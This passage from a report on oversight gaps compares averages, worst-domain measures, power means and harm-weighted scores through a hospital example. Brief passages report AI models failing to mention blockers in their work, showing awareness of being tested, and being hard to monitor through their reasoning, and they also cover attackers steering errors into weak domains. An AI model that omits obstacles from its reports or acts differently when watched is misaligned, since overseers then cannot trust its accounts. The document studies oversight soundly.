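AI models' test scores do largely rise and fall together. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a different group from the one that compared people with AI, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model worked inside two different harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools, so there were 16 configurations to compare. The researchers then applied principal component analysis, a method that looks for shared patterns in a table of scores. With a single shared pattern, the scores would look like this:

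score of configuration c on benchmark b ≈ average score on b + L_b × F_c

Here F_c is the configuration's general ability, and L_b is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. One such factor explained most of the variation in scores. The team also found that 12 benchmarks represented the other 42 fairly well, since each of the 42 ranked the configurations similarly to at least one of the 12 (a rank correlation of 0.7 or more). Some specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent and LabBench, were hard to predict from the others.

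The general factor probably looks stronger here than it would among models of similar ability, because the eight models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest available at the time. Similarly, almost every skill rises with age among children aged 5 to 15, but the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds may be poor at arithmetic.

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, also found limits to what standard benchmarks predict, after testing 35 model configurations on office work such as searching files, processing spreadsheets and querying databases. Rankings on standard benchmarks were a poor guide to performance on this work, and newer models did not always beat older ones from the same family. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which is developing the new benchmark, and the tests left out most of the leading commercial models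 of the time.

Even a perfect general factor would not guarantee that gaps move together, because a gap depends on the overseer as well as the AI. In the contests run by Engels and colleagues, equal improvement in an AI and its overseer would widen the gap in code inspection and narrow it in debate. If the gap widened by 50 points in one and narrowed by 50 in the other, the average would not change.

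The general factor supports averaging better when the overseer is a person whose skill stays constant, because a more capable AI will tend to pull ahead of that person in every domain at once. The figures from Shi and colleagues fit this prediction for two models that differ greatly in ability. Sonnet 4.6 performed better relative to people than the small model Qwen3.5-9B on all eight datasets, but the improvement ranged from 2 points on the household-robot tasks to 74 on the factual questions, where Sonnet could search the web.

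When Gemini 3 Flash replaced Sonnet, another strong model, people's position relative to the AI improved on five datasets and worsened on three. The changes ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13, although chance could explain some of the smaller ones. The average changed by less than 2 points. A buyer choosing between two leading products would therefore learn little from the average about how the switch would affect any one kind of work.

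These are differences in accuracy, not miss rates, so they don't measure how often the AI and its overseer make the same mistake. Two AI models tend to share more mistakes than an AI and a person do. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, and 0.41 between a model's errors and people's.

Research on monitorability comes closer to testing whether oversight itself improves in several domains together. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning what actually led to its answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, gave two small models extra training that rewarded correct answers, and tested versions saved at different stages. They added hints to test questions, and another AI model read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their main score was

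monitorability = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 20% of cases and raises false alarms on 20% of the others scores 0.64, which is about the highest average either model reached.

Versions that were easier to monitor on science questions were generally also easier to monitor on code and general questions. The correlations with mathematics were lower, possibly because many mathematics tests used a different answer format and different hints. So there may be a common factor in monitorability, which would support using an average.

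It doesn't appear to be the same factor as capability. As Qwen3-4B, one of the two models, became more capable, it became easier to monitor on code but harder on mathematics. The other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, became easier to monitor on mathematics and often harder in other domains. Training the Qwen model on science questions made its reasoning slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder on code.

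Xiong and colleagues tested only these two models, both far smaller than today's leading ones, and used an AI as the monitor. Their correlations also describe changes, not levels. If the hospital's miss rates always rose and fell by the same amount, the average would match every change, but staff would still miss 80% of dose errors and 10% of letter errors. The average could then show the trend accurately and still be a bad basis for approving the system in all four domains.

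### Compensation and the meaning of weights

An average lets a small gap in one domain compensate for a large gap in another. The hospital's equal-weight average would be 35% if staff missed 35% of errors in every domain. It would also be 35% if they caught every letter error, missed 20% of errors in each of bills and software, and missed every dose error.

Compensation makes sense when a reduction in one kind of loss can make up for an increase in another. If uncaught errors in both letters and bills mainly take up staff time, the hospital can reasonably accept more of one in return for fewer of the other. Compensation makes less sense when the losses fall on different people or are irreversible. For example, catching more errors in letters does not help a patient harmed by a wrong dose.

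Researchers who combine economic and environmental statistics into a single score for each country have studied this problem in detail. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the weights in a linear average are rates of exchange. For the hospital, the argument goes as follows. Suppose the gap in domain j rises by one point. This adds w_j points to the average. Each point by which the gap in another domain, r, falls takes w_r points off the average. To keep the average constant, the gap in r must therefore fall by

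w_j / w_r points

This ratio does not depend on how large the two gaps already are. In the equal-weight average, a one-point improvement in letters offsets a one-point deterioration in drug doses. In the use-weighted average, where letters have a weight of 0.70 and drug doses 0.01, it offsets a 70-point deterioration. Cutting missed letter errors from 10% to 9.7% would therefore more than offset an increase in missed dose errors from 80% to 100%.

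People who build such scores usually choose weights by asking how important each component is instead. Munda and Nardo, who cite OECD advice to do this, object that a rate of exchange depends on the units of measurement, while importance doesn't. In one of their examples, a sustainability score treats a loss of one percentage point of protected species as equal to a gain of 100 million euros in national income. If the score uses income per person instead, the same trade might be one percentage point for 100 euros. The weight on income then has to change a great deal, even though nobody has changed their mind about how important income or wildlife is.

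Putting every component on a common scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hospital compares itself with others and rescales each miss rate so that the worst hospital scores 100. If the worst miss rate is 20% for letters and 80% for doses, one percentage point becomes 5 points for letters and 1.25 for doses. In an equal-weight average of the rescaled figures, one percentage point on letters then counts as much as four on doses. The director might have chosen equal weights to be neutral, without intending this trade-off.

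Munda and Nardo recommend finding the weights by asking about trades directly. The director would compare two versions of the hospital that differ in only two domains, and adjust one figure until the two seemed equally good. For instance, the director might decide how far missed letter errors could rise before the rise cancelled the benefit of a one-point fall in missed dose errors. If the answer is 14 points, doses should have 14 times the weight of letters. Three such comparisons, and the rule that the weights add up to 1, determine all four weights. The use-weighted average gives letters 70 times the weight of doses, so by this director's judgement it undervalues doses relative to letters by a factor of 14 × 70, or nearly 1,000.

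The method is demanding, and Munda and Nardo add that it can't be applied when the scores are uncertain. That seems too strict for oversight gaps. A director can decide how to trade one true miss rate against another without knowing either exactly, and then work out how much the uncertainty affects the average.

For people who want weights to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend methods that don't allow a large gain in one component to offset a loss in another. In one such method, each domain counts as a vote for whichever of two options does better in it. With equal votes, the assistance tool would win by two to one, since it helps with letters and billing, harms doses and leaves software unchanged. It would lose if the director gave doses more votes than letters and billing combined. The drawback is that the size of a difference no longer matters. A tool that raised missed dose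 errors by a tenth of a point would then lose, just like one that raised them by 10 points.

Munda also supplied the material on aggregation for the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook covers voting methods of this kind as well as ordinary and geometric averages. Geometric averages are power means, a family of averages with an adjustable setting that determines how much compensation they allow.

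### What happens to averages of real results

The comparison of people with Qwen3.5-9B shows how much one domain can influence an average. People's average lead across the eight datasets was 11.4 points, which is larger than their lead on seven of the eight. The exception is FACTS, whose questions call for a web search. Without it, the average lead is 2.7 points. A manager told that people beat the model by 11 points would get quite a different impression from one told 3 points, and neither figure describes a typical dataset very well.

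Weighting the datasets by their number of test questions still leaves the average dependent on FACTS, at about +12 with it and about +7 without it. CulturalBench, the test of cultural knowledge, has nearly 40% of the questions, so people's 9.7-point lead there largely determines the average without FACTS. The researchers chose how many questions to include from each dataset, and there is no reason to expect a workplace to have the same mix.

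With the stronger models, most of the average gap comes from a different dataset, Diff-Aware, which contains questions about when differences between groups matter. On an equal-weight average of the eight datasets, people trailed Sonnet by 8.5 points and Gemini by 6.9. Without Diff-Aware, they trailed each by 3.0. Diff-Aware has only about 2% of the test questions, so weighting each dataset by its number of questions almost removes it from the result. Whether that is a better summary depends on how often the AI would face such questions and on what happens when it gets them wrong.

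A median, the middle value of a sorted list, is less sensitive to extremes. For people against Qwen, the median gap is about +6.5 with FACTS and +5.1 without it. But this would be a serious fault in the hospital example, because the median miss rate is 25% and would still be 25% if staff missed every dose error.

How much one dataset affects the average also depends on how the gap is measured. Excluding FACTS removes three quarters of people's apparent lead in accuracy, but it raises their average miss rate only from 54% to 59%, using the rough estimates given earlier for people checking Qwen. FACTS has much less influence on the average miss rate because its own estimated rate, 20%, is not so far from the others.

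Summaries of how AI models behave have the same problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On two of the tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, includes a test called Blocker Deception.

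An average could easily have hidden this. If a company weighted 20 tests equally, and results worsened by 10 points on two and stayed the same on the rest, the average would worsen by only one point. OpenAI reported the exception alongside the general finding. These tests measure the AI's behaviour, not how many errors people catch, but the omission is directly relevant to oversight because a manager who relies on the AI's account of its work has no reason to look for a missing file that the account doesn't mention.

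Unchanged scores can also be misleading over time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models advance, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. If that is right, the oversight gap could widen without any test result getting worse.

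### A measure of whether an average represents its parts

People who publish an average could add a second number to show how well it represents the separate domains. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose such a number, called HARMONY, for AI benchmarks. It is near 1 when a model does about equally well on all parts of a benchmark and the parts are similar in size, and lower when performance is uneven or a few parts dominate.

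To calculate it, let xᵢ be the model's accuracy on part i, wᵢ the share of questions in that part, and μ the weighted average accuracy. Each part first gets a closeness score, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the average and falls quickly towards 0 as the two move apart:

Kᵢ = exp(−((xᵢ − μ) / b)²)

The constant b sets how quickly the score falls. It depends on how spread out the accuracies are around their median, with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying each closeness score by the size of its part, and dividing by the total, gives shares that add up to 1:

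pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its largest possible value:

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. They grouped questions by similar patterns in a model's predicted answers instead of relying on the questions' existing topic labels. This produced between 2 and 20 groups for each benchmark and model. HARMONY varied substantially across benchmarks.

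They then removed questions that were very similar to others and recalculated the models' accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On PubMedQA, which tests understanding of biomedical research, it changed substantially, and often by more than chance would explain. A model's average on PubMedQA therefore depended a good deal on which kinds of question were most common in the benchmark. A hospital that chose a model by that average could be relying on a mix of questions very different from its own work. The comparison is imperfect because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY.

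They also tracked two versions of the model OLMo 2 through its initial training. HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily, while average accuracy changed only slightly. Someone watching only the average would have missed that the model's performance was becoming more even.

HARMONY was designed for benchmark scores, but it can also be calculated for a gap profile, and it gives the same result for miss rates as for the shares of errors caught. For the hospital without the assistance tool, HARMONY is 0.54 with equal weights and 0.47 with use weights. These fairly low values would be a useful warning against relying on the average. But the mix of cases alone can also produce a low value. With use weights, the hospital would score only 0.60 even if its miss rate were the same in every domain, because most of its cases are letters.

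With the assistance tool, HARMONY is 0.56 with equal weights and still 0.47 with use weights. It hardly changes, although the miss rates now range from 2% to 90% instead of 10% to 80%. One reason is that b grows when the miss rates spread out, so the formula penalizes differences less. Another is that drug doses were already so far from the average that their share was almost zero, so moving them further away makes little difference. A director who checked both measures would see that the average had improved and HARMONY had not worsened.

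Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to the results for each part of a benchmark. It is most useful when a benchmark has so many parts that nobody could read every result, or when nobody has identified the parts in advance. The hospital has only four miss rates, so the director can read them all.

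## Judging by the worst domain

The worst-domain measure is the largest gap in the profile. If x₁ to xₙ are the gaps in n domains, then

worst-domain measure = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

For the hospital, the worst domain is drug doses, where the miss rate rises from 80% to 90% with the assistance tool. Both averages improved with the tool, so only the worst-domain measure would show the director that dose checking got worse.

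The measure allows no compensation between domains, so no result in letters can offset a gap in doses. It also needs no weights, so the director doesn't have to decide how many missed letter errors are as bad as one missed dose error. Splitting a domain can't lower the measure, because a domain's miss rate is an average over its parts, and at least one part must have a rate as high as the whole. Dividing letters into two kinds lowered the equal-weight average, but it would leave the worst-domain measure at 80%.

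The worst-domain measure for people checking Qwen3.5-9B is 73%, based on the rough miss rates estimated earlier. The reasoning puzzles and the deceptive messages both have this rate. Unlike the average, the measure stays the same if the FACTS questions are left out.

### What selects the cases

The choice between an average and the worst domain depends largely on what determines where the errors occur. Let qⱼ be the share of the AI's errors that fall in domain j. Then

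share of errors missed = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₙxₙ

When errors arise from ordinary use, nobody chooses the q's, and the share missed is an average, about 16% for the hospital. Someone who could choose the q's and wanted to get as many errors as possible past the staff would put every error in the domain with the largest gap. The share missed would then equal the worst-domain measure, so that measure is itself an average, calculated for the least favourable mix of errors.

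Research on defence against attacks relies on the same distinction. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a government that must divide its spending between the two threats. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can adapt to the defences they see. Terrorists turned from hijacking to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that a prudent defender should assume that attackers have all the information they need and will use it to do as much damage as they can.

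However, the largest gap may not serve an attacker's aims. In Zhuang and Bier's model, the attacker puts a value on each target. Someone who wants to steal from the hospital would tamper with bills, where staff miss 20% of errors, and would gain nothing from a wrong dose. The relevant figure for that attacker is the largest gap among the domains that handle money.

Many threats are mixed. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, includes a case in which the threat is partly strategic and partly not. For the hospital, suppose that a share s of the errors is steered into the worst domain and the rest fall where they usually do. If m is the share missed in ordinary use, then

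share of errors missed = (1 − s) × m + s × worst-domain measure

Without the assistance tool, m is 16% and the worst-domain measure is 80%. With the tool, m falls to 9% but the worst-domain measure rises to 90%. The tool therefore reduces the number of missed errors as long as s is below about 42%. This comparison counts all errors equally, and the case for the tool is much weaker when errors are weighted by the harm they cause.

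Errors can also collect in the worst domain without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer trains the AI on the staff's corrections, and the AI stops making the errors the staff catch but keeps making the ones they miss. In the table, each domain starts with 100 errors, and each round of training leaves only the missed ones.

| Invented example | Letters | Billing | Software | Doses | Share of errors missed |
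|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| After one round | 10 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 56% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 4 | 9 | 64 | 70% |

The total falls from 400 errors to 78, so the training is worthwhile. But doses now account for 82% of the errors, and the share of errors that staff miss moves towards 80% with each further round, even though they check as well as before. Real training wouldn't remove errors this neatly, but any process that corrects only what overseers notice should shift the mix towards errors they miss, and an average based on the original mix will come to understate the share missed.

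### Weakest links

Economists have a related idea about public goods, which benefit a whole community. Contributions to such a good usually add up, but sometimes only the largest matters, as when several laboratories look for the same cure. In other cases only the smallest matters, which economists call the weakest-link rule. For example, if each family on an island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the island is only as safe as the lowest stretch.

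The hospital's domains are mostly independent, unlike the sections of a sea wall. A clerk who catches a wrong bill prevents a loss even if dosing errors get through. The comparison works better where a failure in one domain can spread to others, for example if malicious code in the scheduling software gave an intruder access to prescriptions.

Even then, the worst-domain measure can be too favourable. Suppose that one dangerous error arises by chance in each domain, that any one of them would bring down the whole system, and that staff catch or miss each independently. The chance that they catch all four is

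0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 10%

which is half the 20% chance of catching the dose error alone. The sea wall is different because a single flood tests every stretch at the same height.

The weakest-link rule also affects how hard people try. When contributions add up, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Economists expect the weakest-link rule to reduce this problem considerably, because nobody can make up for someone else's shortfall. If a hospital judged its departments jointly by the worst one, and that was the pharmacy, the pharmacy staff might try harder because they could no longer rely on progress in billing. The billing staff would have no reason to improve, because their progress wouldn't change the joint result.

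### Maximin reasoning

Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether to judge an option by its worst outcome. Under the maximin rule, a person who doesn't know how things will turn out chooses the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. John Rawls used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the rule amounts to choosing as if an enemy were going to assign your position.

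In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objects that the rule leads to absurd decisions, such as never crossing a street. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires refusing it, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job.

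The worst-domain measure could give a similarly absurd result for the hospital. A tool might let staff catch every error in letters, bills and software, but raise the share of dose errors they miss from 80% to 80.1%. By this measure, the hospital would be worse off with the tool.

Harsanyi objected that people who follow maximin act as if the worst case were certain or nearly so, whatever the evidence. In the formula above, the worst-domain measure is likewise the average with every error placed in the worst domain. The objection is strong when the hospital knows where its errors fall and nothing is changing that. It is much weaker when an opponent chooses where the errors fall, because the opponent may put most of them in the worst domain.

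Rawls had a different defence. He accepted that maximin is not a good general guide to choice under uncertainty, and gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

- There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The cautious option is acceptable, so that people care relatively little about doing better.
- The other options could turn out in ways that people couldn't accept.

Rawls later treated the second and third conditions as the crucial ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first condition fails for drug doses, since the hospital has estimates of how often the AI handles doses and gets them wrong. The other two may well hold, because pharmacists and doctors could go on setting doses as they do now, and letting the AI set them could lead to deaths. But this argument supports caution about doses because a wrong dose can kill, and it would apply even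 if another domain had a higher miss rate.

Another argument for judging by the worst domain is fairness, which Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates from the rule for uncertain choices. On this view, a society should judge its arrangements by how they treat the people who are worst off. Patients who need drugs might similarly object that better letters for other people don't justify worse checking of their doses.

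Harsanyi replied with a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and the other is dying of cancer. If the worst off had priority, the patient with cancer would get the drug and gain a few months, while the other would lose the chance of a normal life. Rawls answered that the criterion is meant for large-scale institutions, not a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi found this unconvincing, because a health service that allocates staff and money among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice.

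Harsanyi accepts maximin for some practical uses, such as income tax studies, where it gives approximate answers without detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. The worst-domain measure has a similar advantage when nobody can agree on how to weight the domains.

### Domains that don't matter

Suppose the hospital also uses the AI to write slogans for its newsletter. Staff don't check them carefully and miss 95% of the errors, but a bad slogan does no harm. The worst-domain measure is now 95% with or without the assistance tool, so it no longer shows the worsening in oversight of doses, which was the main reason to use the measure.

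The usual remedy is to include only domains in which an uncaught error could do more than a certain amount of harm. In the hospital example, any threshold that excludes slogans and keeps doses restores the figures of 80% and 90%. The threshold will sometimes be harder to choose. When a domain is close to it, a small change in the estimated harm can decide whether the domain counts in full or not at all, which can change the measure a great deal. A manager who wanted a better figure could also argue that a domain that worsened it belonged below the threshold.

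The threshold should reflect the damage someone could do deliberately, because that possibility is the best reason for using the measure. An ordinary mistake in a slogan is harmless, but the 95% miss rate would matter if the AI could also add links to the newsletter, because an intruder could then use it to send thousands of patients to a fake payment page.

### Noise in the largest measured gap

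The largest of several measured gaps tends to be an overestimate. Suppose an organisation's staff miss 20% of errors in each of 20 domains, and the organisation tests them on 50 planted errors per domain. By chance, some measured rates will be above 20% and others below, and the highest will be about 31% on average.

This bias grows with the number of domains and shrinks with the number of tests in each. With 4 domains instead of 20, the highest measured rate would average about 26%. With 20 domains and 200 planted errors in each, it would average about 25%. An organisation that divides its work into many domains will therefore look worse than an equally good one that uses few.

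Noise can also look like progress. If the organisation retrained its staff in the domain that came out worst and then retested only that domain, the measured rate would fall from about 31% to about 20% on average, even if the training had no effect.

Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, a paper on the statistics of well-being, caution that the lowest and highest values in a set are often outliers. This is least of a problem when one domain's miss rate is far higher than the others. In the hospital's trial, staff missed 32 of 40 planted dose errors, a rate 50 percentage points higher than in software, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. The worst domain is harder to identify among the eight datasets used to compare people with Qwen. The estimated miss rate of 67% on Diff-Aware rests on only about 30 errors, so its true rate could easily be higher than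 that of the two tasks estimated at 73%.

One remedy is to give a range that allows for having picked the highest of many results. If the worst of the 20 domains had 16 misses out of 50, or 32%, ranges set to cover all 20 domains at once with 95% confidence would put that domain's miss rate between about 15% and 55%. That range reflects the real uncertainty but is not very informative, and only more tests would narrow it. The director also has to decide which end to use. The upper end is safer for approving a system, though it penalises domains with little data, while the lower end is more useful for finding domains that are almost certainly bad.

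### Progress that doesn't show

If the hospital's staff learned to catch every error in letters, bills and software, the worst-domain measure would still be 80%, and a director who reported only that number would seem to have achieved nothing.

It can also be a poor guide to where to spend money. Suppose a training budget could reduce missed dose errors by 1 point or missed billing errors by 15. If doses are the worst domain, the measure always favours the first, as priority for the worst off favoured the patient with cancer. That may be right here, because dose errors are so harmful, but the measure would give the worst domain the same priority even if its errors were the less harmful ones.

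A simple improvement is to report the second-largest gap as well. The hospital's two largest gaps are 80% and 30% without the tool, and 90% and 30% with it. The second-largest gap shows how far the measure could fall if the hospital fixed only its worst domain. Once the gap for doses fell below 30%, software would be the worst domain, and an opponent who had been exploiting doses could switch to software.

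Rawls favoured a stricter version for comparing societies, which Harsanyi describes in a footnote. If two societies are equally good for their worst-off members, one compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Measured miss rates are rarely exactly equal, so a hospital that copied this would have to count small differences as ties. That can lead to contradictions. Take three invented systems and treat worst gaps within 5 points of each other as tied:

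| System | Worst gap | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 84% | 40% |
| C | 88% | 30% |

A and B count as tied on their worst gap, so B wins because its second-worst gap is smaller. C beats B in the same way. But A beats C because their worst gaps differ by 8 points, so each system loses to another and none is best. Reporting the worst and second-worst gaps side by side avoids this cycle but leaves the decision to the director.

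### Power means

Power means provide a range of measures between the average and the worst domain. With weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the power mean with exponent p is

power mean = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average. Higher exponents make large gaps count for more, because raising 80 to a power increases it by a much larger factor than raising 10 to the same power. As p grows without limit, the result approaches the largest gap, and the weights cease to matter as long as none of them is zero. For the hospital, equal weights give these results:

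| Exponent | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 35% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 48% |
| 4 | 57% | 64% |
| Infinity (worst domain) | 80% | 90% |

With equal weights, the tool looks like an improvement only for exponents below about 1.3, so even a slight move away from the average reverses the result. When domains are weighted by use, doses get only a hundredth of the total weight, and the result reverses at an exponent of about 3.

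Higher exponents allow less compensation. With equal weights, suppose staff went from missing 10% of letter errors to missing none. In the ordinary average, this would offset a rise of 10 points in missed dose errors. With an exponent of 2, it would offset a rise of only 0.6 points, and with an exponent of 4, only 0.005 points. In the worst-domain measure, it wouldn't offset any rise. A director could therefore choose the exponent by deciding which trades seem acceptable, as Munda and Nardo recommend for weights.

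*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies power means to AI models' scores on different abilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored models on ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and memory, and taken the ordinary average. OpenAI's GPT-5, now superseded, averaged 58%. Its geometric mean (the power mean as the exponent approaches 0) was 16%, and its harmonic mean (exponent −1) was 0%. Fourati preferred to average the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gave GPT-5 a score of 24%. The same method lowered the older GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%.

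GPT-5 fell mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a very small constant. Making that constant a thousand times larger, though still tiny, would roughly double GPT-5's geometric mean. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two such different scales to agree.

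Fourati rejected the pure minimum because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. The worst-domain measure similarly doesn't reflect progress in other domains.

High numbers are good in Fourati's scores but bad in a gap profile, so penalising weaknesses requires an exponent below 1 for ability scores and above 1 for miss rates. A hospital that copied the harmonic mean and applied it to its four miss rates would get 20%, well below the average of 35%. With the assistance tool, it would get 6%, which would almost completely hide the worsening in doses.

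### An interval instead of a number

Mazziotta and Pareto, who work at Italy's national statistics institute, propose reporting an interval instead of choosing an exponent. The interval runs from the ordinary average, which allows full compensation, to the worst value, which allows none. The more uneven the components are, the longer the interval is. If all the hospital's gaps were equal, it would shrink to a single point.

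They tried this on five measures of well-being in 20 Italian regions, including income, life expectancy and unemployment. Higher scores were better, so each region's interval ran from its lowest score to its average. Calabria's interval was 81.7 to 86.2 and Sicily's was 75.8 to 81.6, so Calabria ranked above Sicily at any degree of compensation. Liguria's interval, 92.4 to 100.6, lay inside the Aosta Valley's, 89.4 to 101.2. Liguria had a higher lowest score but a lower average, so the order of these two regions depended on the degree of compensation.

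The hospital's interval is 35% to 80% without the assistance tool and 33% to 90% with it. Because the first interval lies inside the second, the case for the tool depends on how much the better checking of letters and bills can make up for the worse checking of doses. The director could not see this from the average or the worst domain alone.

These intervals allow for different degrees of compensation but not for different weights. If the domains are weighted by use, the hospital's interval would be 14.5% to 80% without the tool and 7% to 90% with it. The intervals are also not confidence intervals, and the end set by the worst domain is subject to all the noise described above.

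The two ends of the interval can also mislead if a harmless domain sets one of them. With the newsletter slogans included and all five domains weighted equally, the interval is 47% to 95% without the tool and 45% to 95% with it. Neither end is worse with the tool, but the power mean with an exponent of 4 rises from 70% to 74%, because doses still affect every measure between the two ends. The director would have to exclude the slogans before calculating the interval, just as for the worst-domain measure.

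## Weighting each gap by the harm it could let through

The worst-domain measure can discount harmless work, such as the newsletter slogans, only by leaving it out. A risk-weighted measure includes every domain and weights each domain's gap by how often the hospital uses the AI in that domain, how often the AI makes mistakes there and how much harm an uncaught mistake does.

For domain j, let vⱼ be the number of cases, eⱼ the AI's error rate, xⱼ the miss rate and hⱼ the average harm from an uncaught error. Cases times error rate gives the number of AI errors. Multiplying that by the miss rate gives the number that get past the staff, and multiplying again by the harm gives the damage they do. The sum over all domains is

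expected uncaught harm = v₁e₁x₁h₁ + v₂e₂x₂h₂ + … + vₙeₙxₙhₙ

The table works this out for 1,000 of the hospital's cases, with one uncaught letter error again as the unit of harm.

| Per 1,000 cases (all figures invented) | AI errors | Uncaught errors | Uncaught harm | Uncaught harm with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Billing | 6 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Scheduling software | 3.6 | 1.08 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
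| Drug doses | 0.2 | 0.16 | 160 | 180 |
| **Total** | 23.8 | 3.84 | 189 | 205 |

Drug doses account for 85% of the harm but only 1% of the cases, while letters make up 70% of the cases and less than 1% of the harm. The assistance tool raises total harm from 189 to 205 units, although it lowers both averages. With the tool, staff miss 1.72 fewer errors in letters and bills, which removes about 4 units of harm, but they miss 0.02 more dose errors, which adds 20.

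Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The hospital's staff catch 84% of the AI's errors but prevent only 40% of the expected harm, or 127 of the 316 expected if nobody checked its work. With the tool, they would catch 91% of the errors but prevent less of the harm, 35%.

Dividing 189 by 316 gives a risk-weighted gap of 60%. This is still an average of the four miss rates, but each domain is weighted by its share of the harm that would occur without checking, so doses get 63% of the weight and letters 4%. A lower miss rate in one domain can still offset a higher one in another, at a rate that depends on harm. To offset a one-point rise in the miss rate for doses, the miss rate for letters would have to fall by about 14 points, which is close to the ratio in the earlier example of the director who set weights by comparing trades.

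The total doesn't show whether the hospital would be better off without the AI, because people make mistakes too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI misuse, subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. Suppose the hospital's doctors now get 1% of doses wrong and pharmacists miss 60% of those errors. Dosing errors then already cause 60 units of harm per 1,000 cases, and the AI would add 100.

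### Why volume matters as much as skill

Because the factors multiply, doubling the number of cases does as much harm as doubling the miss rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI triples the number of applications, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then makes 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as many harmful approvals as before, even though each decision is more reliable.

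A figure per 1,000 cases stays the same when the hospital handles three times as many cases, so it can't show this kind of change. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. It also stresses that risk may change with the conditions of deployment and is not a fixed property of an AI model. A hospital with 1,000 cases a month would expect 189 units of harm a month, and one with 3,000 would expect 567. To get back to 189 by better checking alone, the larger hospital would have to cut every miss rate to a third of its present level. The miss rate for doses, for example, would have to fall from 80% to about 27%.

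More work can also make the checking worse. Naito's condition for proper review is

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time that each needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, reviewers have to skip items or hurry. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have time to check 20 doses a day and the AI starts to recommend 60. If they check 20 as before and approve the other 40 unread, the miss rate rises from 80% to 93%. Tripling the volume then multiplies the harm by 3.5. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

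Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that accept submissions from anyone. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital has more control over its volume. The director could let the AI recommend half as many doses, which would cut the expected harm from its dosing errors from 160 to 80 even if checking did not improve. Somebody else would then have to set the remaining doses.

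### Rare disasters

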